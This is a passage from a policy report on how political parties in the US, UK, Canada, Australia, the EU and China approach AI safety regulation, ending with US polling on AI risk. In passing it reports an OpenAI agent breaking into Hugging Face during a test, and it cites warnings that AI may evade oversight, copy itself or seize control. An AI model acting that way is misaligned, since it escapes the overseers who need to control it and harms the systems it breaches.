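The arrangements inside the companies have a better chance of lasting. If the companies keep to the December deadline, they will have had safety teams and auditors for about two years when Trump's term ends in January 2029. By then, audit firms would have staff and income that depended on the work, much as airlines came to depend on deregulation. Investors could also press the companies to keep these arrangements. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus for a public share sale, so shareholders would have a reason to ask what the board's safety committee was doing.

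But a company can dissolve a committee or hire a more lenient auditor as easily as it made the promise, and it will be most tempted to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it. The common standards may be the most useful part for a later government, because Congress or a state could copy them into law. A Democratic president might keep the standards under another name, as Trump's administration did when it kept Biden's testing institute and renamed it CAISI.

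## British parties since the 2024 election

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so, and a cabinet minister was arguing against one. Meanwhile, more than 125 MPs and peers from several parties backed a campaign to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security, but neither the government nor the official opposition adopted the campaign's demands.

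### Labour's missing AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said they would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but they listed no bill to do so. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, expected to legislate within a year and make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By June 2025 he was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. In December she told the Commons science committee that she would legislate where needed but did not commit to an AI bill.

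Ministers gave similar answers in the House of Lords. Early in 2026 one said the government would "legislate where necessary", according to Westminster Brief (2026), a website that publishes parliamentary transcripts. On 4 June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes opened a debate on the case for an AI bill covering all sectors, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a similar website. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

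In February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Kyle had also renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak set up, the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer work on bias or free speech. Liberal Democrats in both Houses later complained that the new name confused safety with security. But the institute kept its work on extreme risk, including loss of control. The American government left loss of control out when it gave its own institute a new name and remit, four months after the British change.

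The British institute still had no legal right to test models. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30, all with the developers' consent. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The binding rules that Kyle described in 2024 were meant to prevent such refusals.

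### Two debates and a written answer

Labour's clearest statement on superintelligence before the change of prime minister was a written answer of 3 December 2025 from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". He listed two dangers that the AI Security Institute was studying: AI helping people with chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous systems.

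A week later, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate by warning of human extinction and asking for an AI bill that the parties would write together. Most of the other speakers were more concerned about chatbots, deepfakes, scams and copyright, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, was the only one to call for a ban on superintelligence, and he said the ban would have to be global.

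The three front-bench speakers said little about extreme risk:

- Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, asked when the AI bill would come and proposed an international AI safety agency based in Britain. She mentioned superintelligence only as a subject she had not had time to cover.
- Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, accused Labour of repeatedly putting off its promised regulation, but warned against copying the European Union's approach. He thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI.
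- Narayan, for the government, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, for example by applying equality law to a system that screens job applicants. He declined to predict when a bill might come.

The House of Lords discussed extreme risk more directly on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative backbencher, asked what the government was doing about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control". In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), all three front benches treat loss of control as a serious subject.

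Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, wanted binding legislation in place before superintelligence arrived. He asked whether regulating AI only at the point of use gave its developers "a free pass". Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, said the warnings from MI5 and others showed how dangerous the technology was. He wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental tasks), better coordinated global standards, and research into keeping AI aligned with human goals. Lord Leong, for Labour, said AI had to stay within human control and mentioned a fund of up to £15 million for research on that problem. He credited the Conservatives with founding the AI Security Institute.

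Labour and Conservative spokesmen therefore agree that losing control of AI is a danger worth preparing for, and both parties support a state institute that studies it. That helps explain why the institute survived a change of government. But the parties have not agreed to require anything of companies. Their agreement also rests on what junior spokesmen said in debates that got little press coverage, so few voters or backbenchers will have taken it as a cue from their party.

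### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, now minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reports that Narayan told the Financial Times the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would regulate to deal with risks to jobs and national security.

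On 9 September, as two Anthropic researchers were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about the model that Anthropic had reportedly withheld. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security", added that it could also make people safer, and invited MPs "on all sides of the House" to join the government's discussions. This was an unusually direct offer of cross-party work from a prime minister. But Burnham said much less about the danger than Sunak had in 2023, and less than his own minister had written nine months earlier.

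At Labour's conference that autumn, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to follow this with a global code. Narayan said there that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) asked John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, about this, and he said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime, and a company that paid for its data could train any model it liked.

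The government then moved towards legislation after all. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan called frontier AI a question of national security and of "democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). His plans included changes to existing laws and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Days later, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes it, the state will have the right of access it has lacked since 2023.

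Two parliamentary committees wanted stronger AI safeguards. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new statutory system of oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal powers to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to stop a dangerous system. That committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, but they do not speak for their parties.

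Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British AI law in December. He told the BBC that it was "not something any one country could pass" and that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026). The same objection could apply to the October clause, since a company that objected to inspection could also keep its models out of Britain. Ministers seem to see inspection powers as a security measure and general duties as a threat to investment, although both would bind the same companies.

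### Where the parties stand

The table applies the five-step scale to each party's position in December 2026.

| Party | Main evidence | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Narayan named loss of control as a risk to prepare for. The 2024 promise of binding rules remains unmet, but ministers have proposed powers to inspect and test. | 4 |
| Conservatives | Camrose treated loss of control as a real danger and wanted global standards. Spencer doubted that hostile states would obey international rules. | 4, weakly |
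| Liberal Democrats | Clement-Jones called for binding legislation before superintelligence arrives. | 5, on one spokesman's word |
| SNP | 2024 manifesto | 2, barely |
| Greens | 2024 manifesto | 2 |
| Reform UK | 2024 manifesto | 1 |

The last three entries in the table are the least certain. None of these parties' MPs spoke in the Westminster Hall debate, so the table relies on positions that are more than two years old, and the parties may have said more since. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, told the Lords she doubted that systems like today's chatbots would ever reach human-level intelligence, and was more worried about relying on AI during power cuts. Her doubts do not show that her party denies the risk.

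### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI is a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In Britain it has recruited MPs and peers one at a time, asking them to recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat and to support binding rules for the most powerful AI.

More than 100 supporters had signed up to the campaign while Starmer was prime minister, led by Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. They wanted Starmer to resist pressure from the White House, which opposed strict regulation (City AM, *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). By the end of July 2026 the campaign had more than 125 supporters and was led by Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who is now a peer (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally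 recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

The supporters who have campaigned publicly include Browne, Berger and the MP Alex Sobel from Labour, and Goldsmith from the Conservatives. A related letter in September also had Liberal Democrat and SNP signatories. The campaign has clearly crossed party lines, but it is harder to say how evenly, because press reports give no breakdown of supporters by party.

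The total is small, at under a tenth of the members of the two Houses. Several of the best-known supporters are peers or former ministers, who have little to lose by disagreeing with their leaders because peers do not stand for election and most former ministers no longer expect promotion.

ControlAI also helped some members prepare their speeches. Lord Fairfax thanked the group for its support in January 2026, as did Labour's Lord Hunt later that month when he opened a debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Several peers in the first debate quoted the same warnings from AI executives, and Baroness Cass said she could leave out some of her quotations because the House had already heard them. The speakers may well have been sincere, but they did not all assess the risk independently.

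### Alex Sobel's bill

ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence and published it on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced it in the Commons the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

An earlier copy of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than its intelligence. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids the vague comparison with human ability in the American Sanders–Casar bill.

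A prosecutor would still struggle to prove that an unfinished system could defeat the British state. Most of the draft therefore deals with "precursors", which are easier to observe:

- **Resources.** The government would have to list computing power as a precursor. It could require large suppliers, such as data centre operators, to record who their customers are, how much computing power they use and, where known, what for. Any supplier that suspected a crime under the act would have to report it.
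- **Skills.** The draft names four: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. They count only if a system can do them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at them, for instance by filtering training data.
- **Accelerants.** The draft names one, automated AI research. It would be a crime to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research unless a person had approved the aims and methods before each important stage.

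It would also be a crime to develop superintelligence, whether intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate it. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would normally have to order that the models involved be destroyed. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it meant to do good or had followed a voluntary safety code.

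The rules on skills and automated research would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Leading AI companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and they train models to write software, which tends to make the models better at hacking. Google DeepMind, based in London, might have to change how it works or move some of that work abroad. The bill's supporters would see these effects as the purpose of the law, but they also give a government that wants AI investment an obvious reason to reject the bill.

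On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers, the Labour MP John McDonnell, Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer people signed this letter than ControlAI's general statement. Some of the statement's supporters may have missed the letter, but supporting a ban is also a much more specific commitment than recognising a threat.

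The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Two days before the letter, a Cabinet Office spokesperson had said that no country could tackle the risks alone and that policy should follow the evidence, which Britain would gather by testing models. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, took a middle position. He asked Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which would allow the development Sobel wanted to prohibit.

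The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills come behind other private members' bills, so MPs rarely have time to debate them, and a single objection is then enough to stop one. We know of no report of what happened that day, and a vote in favour would have been a well-publicised defeat for the government, so the bill most likely made no progress. Sobel expected it mainly to "compel the government to reckon with the threats", as he wrote on PoliticsHome, a political news site.

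Backbenchers who campaigned for a climate law won the government over only after David Cameron, then opposition leader, took up their cause. The campaign against superintelligence has far fewer supporters in Parliament than the climate campaign had, and Kemi Badenoch has not put similar pressure on Burnham.

### The case for a ban and the case against

Lord Fairfax argued that AI companies were racing to build something they admitted could destroy humanity, and that people would not be able to switch it off once it existed. He thought there might be only five years left to act. Goldsmith wanted superintelligence prohibited until somebody knew how to control it. He suggested that governments could enforce this by monitoring the chips that the most advanced AI depends on, the few very specialised machines that can make them, and the enormous data centres where they are used. Governments could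 then see who was able to build a superintelligence.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative, offered a useful precedent for a ban, though she did not ask for one. In the early 1980s a British committee under Mary Warnock settled on a 14-day limit for keeping human embryos alive for research. At the time nobody could keep one alive for more than a couple of days, so the limit did not interrupt any research, and it has lasted 40 years. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence likewise want the limit set before anyone can reach it. In another debate, a peer pointed out that more than 98 per cent of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (Westminster Brief). But superintelligence would offer a military advantage, which embryo research did not, and armies have not yet used it and learned its limits, as they had with chemical weapons.

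In the Westminster Hall debate, Spencer made the best case against a global ban. He argued that hostile states would ignore it, and that Britain would need advanced AI to detect cyberattacks and biological threats and to counter other countries' systems. Camrose also noted that some countries and companies had more to gain from moving fast than from moving safely. If only careful countries obeyed a ban, the least careful ones would be left developing the most dangerous technology.

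Others doubted that governments should regulate the technology itself. The Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley compared doing so to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Leong feared that, without a shared scientific understanding of AI, governments might overcorrect and hold back innovation. These are reasonable points about AI that screens job applicants, but they don't address loss of control. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before it had users whose conduct a government could regulate.

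Fairfax and Spencer disagree most deeply about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Spencer assumes that a hostile state could build one and use it against Britain. If Fairfax is right, that state would lose control of it too, and would have its own reasons to accept a ban. But a government that believed it could control the system would still be tempted to cheat. Goldsmith's plan to monitor chips and data centres is meant to catch such cheating. Spencer did not discuss the plan, and Goldsmith did not explain how inspectors would get into a Chinese or American data centre.

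## Parties in Canada, Australia, the European Union and China

Canadian lawmakers have their own campaign to ban superintelligence, and an entire party, the Bloc Québécois, has joined it, which has not happened in Britain or the United States. The Bloc runs candidates only in Quebec and has never governed Canada.

### Canada

ControlAI, the group behind the British campaign, launched its Canadian campaign days before Mark Carney's Liberal government published its AI strategy on 4 June 2026. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, supporters ask Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The phrase comes from 1980s arms control talks and means that countries check each other's compliance.

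The campaign counts more than 30 lawmakers as supporters, but the longest list of names, in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, has 16. The higher total probably includes every Bloc MP, because Martin Champoux signed for all of them. The table leaves out one independent MP and six senators who don't sit with any of these parties.

| Party | Named supporters of a ban | Party's own position | Step |
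|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | MPs Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault | The government signed a declaration that names loss of control | 4 |
| Conservatives | MPs William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen; Senator Mary Jane McCallum | Wants safeguards for privacy, security and jobs; no stated position on extreme risk that we know of | 2 |
| Bloc Québécois | Champoux, for all Bloc MPs | Wants a treaty banning superintelligence | 5 |
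| NDP | None | Wants strong regulation; no stated position on extreme risk that we know of | 2 |

All three Liberals are former cabinet ministers, like some of the best-known British supporters. ControlAI had briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in about nine months, so most of them have apparently not signed.

Canada's Liberal government under Justin Trudeau introduced a general AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have placed duties on companies with "high-impact" AI systems, and ministers later proposed to cover general-purpose models too. But the act defined harm as injury, loss or bias affecting individuals, a definition poorly suited to catastrophes. The bill was still in committee in January 2025 when Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, so it lapsed along with all other unfinished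 government bills. Parliament had not voted it down, but Mark Carney's government did not bring it back. Evan Solomon, Carney's AI minister, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

Canada's voluntary measures have lasted longer. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, 46 organisations have signed a 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI, and a national AI safety institute opened in November 2024. Both remained in place after Trudeau left office, but the governing party has not changed since they were introduced.

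When Carney presented the strategy, he named deepfakes, unsafe chatbots and disinformation as risks (Taylor, *As Carney releases his government AI strategy*, 2026). Jamil Jivani, a Conservative MP, replied that many Canadians "rightfully distrust AI" and accused Carney of failing to hold corporate power to account. Don Davies, the NDP's leader in Parliament, wanted "strong guardrails" and criticised OpenAI for not telling the authorities about a user who later attacked a school. The NDP called the strategy "reckless and inadequate" (Strickland, *NDP MP Calls Federal AI Strategy ‘Superficial’*, 2026).

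Canada's Conservatives attack the government for protecting people too little, whereas US Republicans attacked Joe Biden for regulating too much. David Cameron was in a similar position to Canada's Conservatives when, as opposition leader, he pushed Britain's Labour government into a climate law. But the Canadian party's complaints are about jobs and privacy, and a government could satisfy them without doing anything about loss of control over AI.

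Solomon was cautious when the warnings from Anthropic's researchers reached Canada in September. He spoke of "real concerns" and pointed to a new regulator that would come with privacy legislation (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist*, 2026). When asked at a conference a week later whether AI posed an existential risk, he said, "We take all the risks seriously" (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). The same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI research by Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero.

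The government was more direct in international texts. That month Canada joined a call for stronger oversight of AI while the United States was rejecting regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The leaders of Finland and Norway had organised the call, which aims to keep the most advanced models under human control, and 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it at its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Its supporters ask for mandatory testing and raise the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

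On 9 November Canada signed a second text in Paris with five other governments and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and "loss of control". They also promised to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format so others can compare them.

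The Liberals reached step 4 this way, and would reach step 5 if they promised Canadians the compulsory tests they have called for abroad. But a diplomatic text is a weak party cue, because few voters or backbenchers will read it. In January 2026 a witness, in evidence published by Canada's House of Commons, urged MPs to make AI a cabinet priority and coordinate action with the opposition parties. We know of no such coordination between the parties.

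### Australia

Australia's Labor government moved towards binding rules on AI, then backed away from them while still in power. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. He also wanted the guardrails to cover advanced general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee all their uses.

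That November a Senate committee with a Labor chair recommended a dedicated AI law that would cover such models. The Greens thought the committee's report was weak compared with European and Californian rules. Senators from the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, dissented. They called AI a serious threat to cybersecurity, national security and democratic institutions, but wanted safeguards that would not reduce jobs or growth.

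Labor won the May 2025 election easily, but Husic lost his cabinet post after a dispute between the party's factions. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws. The government also planned to open an AI safety institute in the first half of 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an agreement under which it would work with Canada's institute.

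The guardrails were only a proposal, so Labor could abandon them without a vote. The change of minister may have mattered less than pressure from business and the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that had recommended pausing the guardrails. We know of no later return to mandatory guardrails, but the plan predates the warnings of September 2026, and Labor may have changed its position since.

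We know of no stated position on human extinction or permanent loss of control from Labor, the Coalition or the Greens. Andrew Leigh, a Labor assistant minister, discussed AI in a 2021 book on existential risk, but a member's book doesn't commit the party. On this evidence, all three are at step 2. Of the three, the Greens have asked for the strictest rules.

Climate policy gives Australian leaders a reason to be wary of cross-party agreements. In 2009 the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to support Labor's emissions trading scheme. He lost the leadership by one vote to Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. Labor later passed a carbon price with the Greens, and Abbott's government repealed it in 2014, two years after it took effect. Labor and the Greens together won enough Senate seats in 2025 to pass an AI law the same way, but a later government could repeal that too.

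### The European Union

No single party governs the European Union, so its laws start with broader support. The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Most of the votes in favour came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew group and the Greens. The votes against and the abstentions came mostly from the nationalist right and The Left. The member states' governments approved the act unanimously in May.

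The act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The model's developer must:

- notify the European Commission, the EU's executive
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against cyberattacks and theft.

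These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The risks listed in the act's preamble include weapons, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

The four groups' votes put them at step 5 on both misuse and loss of control, but the vote is poor evidence of what their members feared. A member could have supported the act for its rules on facial recognition, hiring or credit scores. There is clearer evidence for Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president and an EPP politician, who quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction to the Parliament in September 2023. Three years later she said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss how Europe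 could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The Canadian Press. National politicians differ. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said the calls to slow down served American AI companies, yet France signed the Paris declaration two months later.

Despite the act's broad support, the Commission proposed changing it in November 2025, less than two years after the vote. Its simplification package, called the digital omnibus, would delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed were late. In March 2026 the Parliament backed its own version by 569 votes to 45. In May its negotiators and the member states agreed to move the deadline for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI inside products such as machinery to August 2028.

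Only 45 members voted against delaying the act, so much of the majority for the delay must have come from the groups that had passed it. This fits Maltzman and Shipan's finding that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by unified ones. The June 2024 election had moved the Parliament to the right, but the centrist groups did not need a new majority to force the delay on them, because they, like the governments in the Council, had become more worried about Europe's economy.

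The package left the main duties on systemic-risk models in place. These duties were already in force and fall on a small number of companies, most of them American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused. Patashnik's theory would predict that rules survive better once companies have adapted to them. But European politicians may have found it easier to relieve European employers and manufacturers than American AI companies.

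### China

No rival party can replace the Chinese Communist Party in government, so its AI policy needs only its own leaders' support. In October 2018 Xi Jinping, the party's leader, told the Politburo, its two dozen or so most senior members, that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. China's Global AI Governance Initiative called in 2023 for AI to remain under human control. The party's Central Committee decided in July 2024 to set up a system for supervising AI safety. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies.

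We can't tell from Xi's words alone whether by "controllable" he meant that engineers can correct an AI system or that the party can censor it. A state standards committee warned more specifically in September 2024 that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Its framework is voluntary, and the committee does not speak for the party. The party is probably at step 4, since its leader has asked for action and official policy is that humans must stay in control of AI, but we know of no speech in which Xi mentions human extinction from AI.

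China has also discussed misuse with the United States. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the GCSP opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

Chinese policies can last for decades or end within weeks. The party kept its one-child policy from about 1980 until 2015, through several changes of leader. Xi praised the strict "zero-Covid" policy at the party congress of October 2022, but officials abandoned most of it that December after protests, rising infections and economic damage. No opposition party could use his speech against him in parliament or in an election campaign. The next congress is due in 2027, and a new leader, or Xi himself, could reinterpret "controllable" just as easily.

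### Who can reverse a policy

In a two-party system, one election can bring to power people who never accepted that the danger is real. Canada and Australia are closer to two-party systems than their number of parties suggests, because only the Liberals or Conservatives in Canada, and Labor or the Coalition in Australia, are likely to lead a government. The Bloc's support for a ban matters mainly when a Canadian government lacks a majority and needs its votes. The Bloc could then ask for treaty talks in return, though it would probably have to give up something that matters more to Quebec.

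In China, no rival party can win an election and repeal a safety rule, but none can help protect a rule by embarrassing the leadership for dropping it.

In the European Union, no single election replaces the whole coalition, because national governments change at different times and only the Commission can formally propose most changes to the law. The European People's Party (EPP) has the most influence over what happens next, because it is the largest group in the Parliament and since 2024 has been able to form a majority with either the centre or the groups to its right. In November 2025 it used right-wing votes to cut companies' environmental and human rights duties, over the objections of most Socialists. It could try to weaken the AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models in the same way, although those duties passed with the Socialists' votes.

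## What each party's voters think, 2021 to 2026

Most voters in both American parties want rules for advanced AI, so a leader of either party could propose some without defying its supporters. But Democrats have become more worried than Republicans about the danger, and each party's voters trust the government more when their own party runs it. Almost all the polls that compare parties are American, and few cover extreme risk.

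### Republicans used to be the more worried party

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. That year 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The Republican share was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the parties were level by 2025, at 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults between 9 and 15 June that year, and the article appeared in November.

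Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI fell from 59 per cent among Republicans and rose from 46 per cent among Democrats, which brought the parties level. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the national figure hardly changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it was 52 per cent in both 2023 and June 2026. The article compares age groups rather than parties, so it doesn't show whether Democrats have since moved ahead.

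An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026 suggests that Democrats are more negative about AI than Republicans (Smith, 2026, *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*). Among Democrats, 20 per cent were positive about AI and 56 per cent negative, while Republicans were evenly split, with 33 per cent positive and 33 per cent negative. But neither NBC nor Pew asked about catastrophe, and people may dislike AI because of jobs, privacy or electricity bills.

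### Trust follows the party in power

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that by February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. Good Morning America suggested that the change of president might explain why Democrats had become the less confident party.

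The timing supports that explanation. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The wording was slightly different, but the new administration had very little record on AI to judge. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country. If this pattern continues, a federal agency that tests AI models could lose one party's trust and gain the other's at each change of government, even if its work stays the same.

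A similar gap has opened in views of some AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) overstated the result when it wrote that Democrats now had "almost no favorable view of such companies". In the same poll, 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans.

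Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only one point. Early in 2026 the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Democrats had turned against AI companies in general, they would probably have rated Anthropic lower too. The gaps for other companies may therefore reflect how close those companies seem to Trump more than how dangerous people think AI is.

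These scores are also less precise than they look, because each is based on about 325 people, with fewer from each party, according to Axios' description of the method (2026). Harris also changed its scoring formula in 2026, but this changed company scores by only 0.1 points on average.

### Fear of catastrophe

In August 2023, 78 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, as the radio station WIOD (2023) reported. Two years later, the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether AI *will* threaten the future of humanity, and 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said yes, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. "Will" is a much stronger claim than "could someday", which may explain why both figures were lower, but Democrats were now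 the more worried party. Democrats were also more worried in March 2026, when YouGov asked about the danger of any technology, not only AI, ending the human race; 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were worried.

The clearest sign of a trend comes from another YouGov comparison, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, though it covers ideology rather than party. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

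The gap between the parties also depends on the level of concern being measured. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Some opinions may have changed in between, but the results are compatible, because people can see AI as somewhat risky without considering the risks very serious.

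YouGov took that September poll just after AI companies' leaders and researchers had warned of disaster. Other polls that month also found widespread fear:

- About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, identifies it as a Politico poll.
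- Most Americans worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 per cent more about AI agents doing so on their own.

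The warnings seem to have had less effect on views about the pace of AI. In February, Pew found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, the figure was 64 per cent, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

### Support for rules

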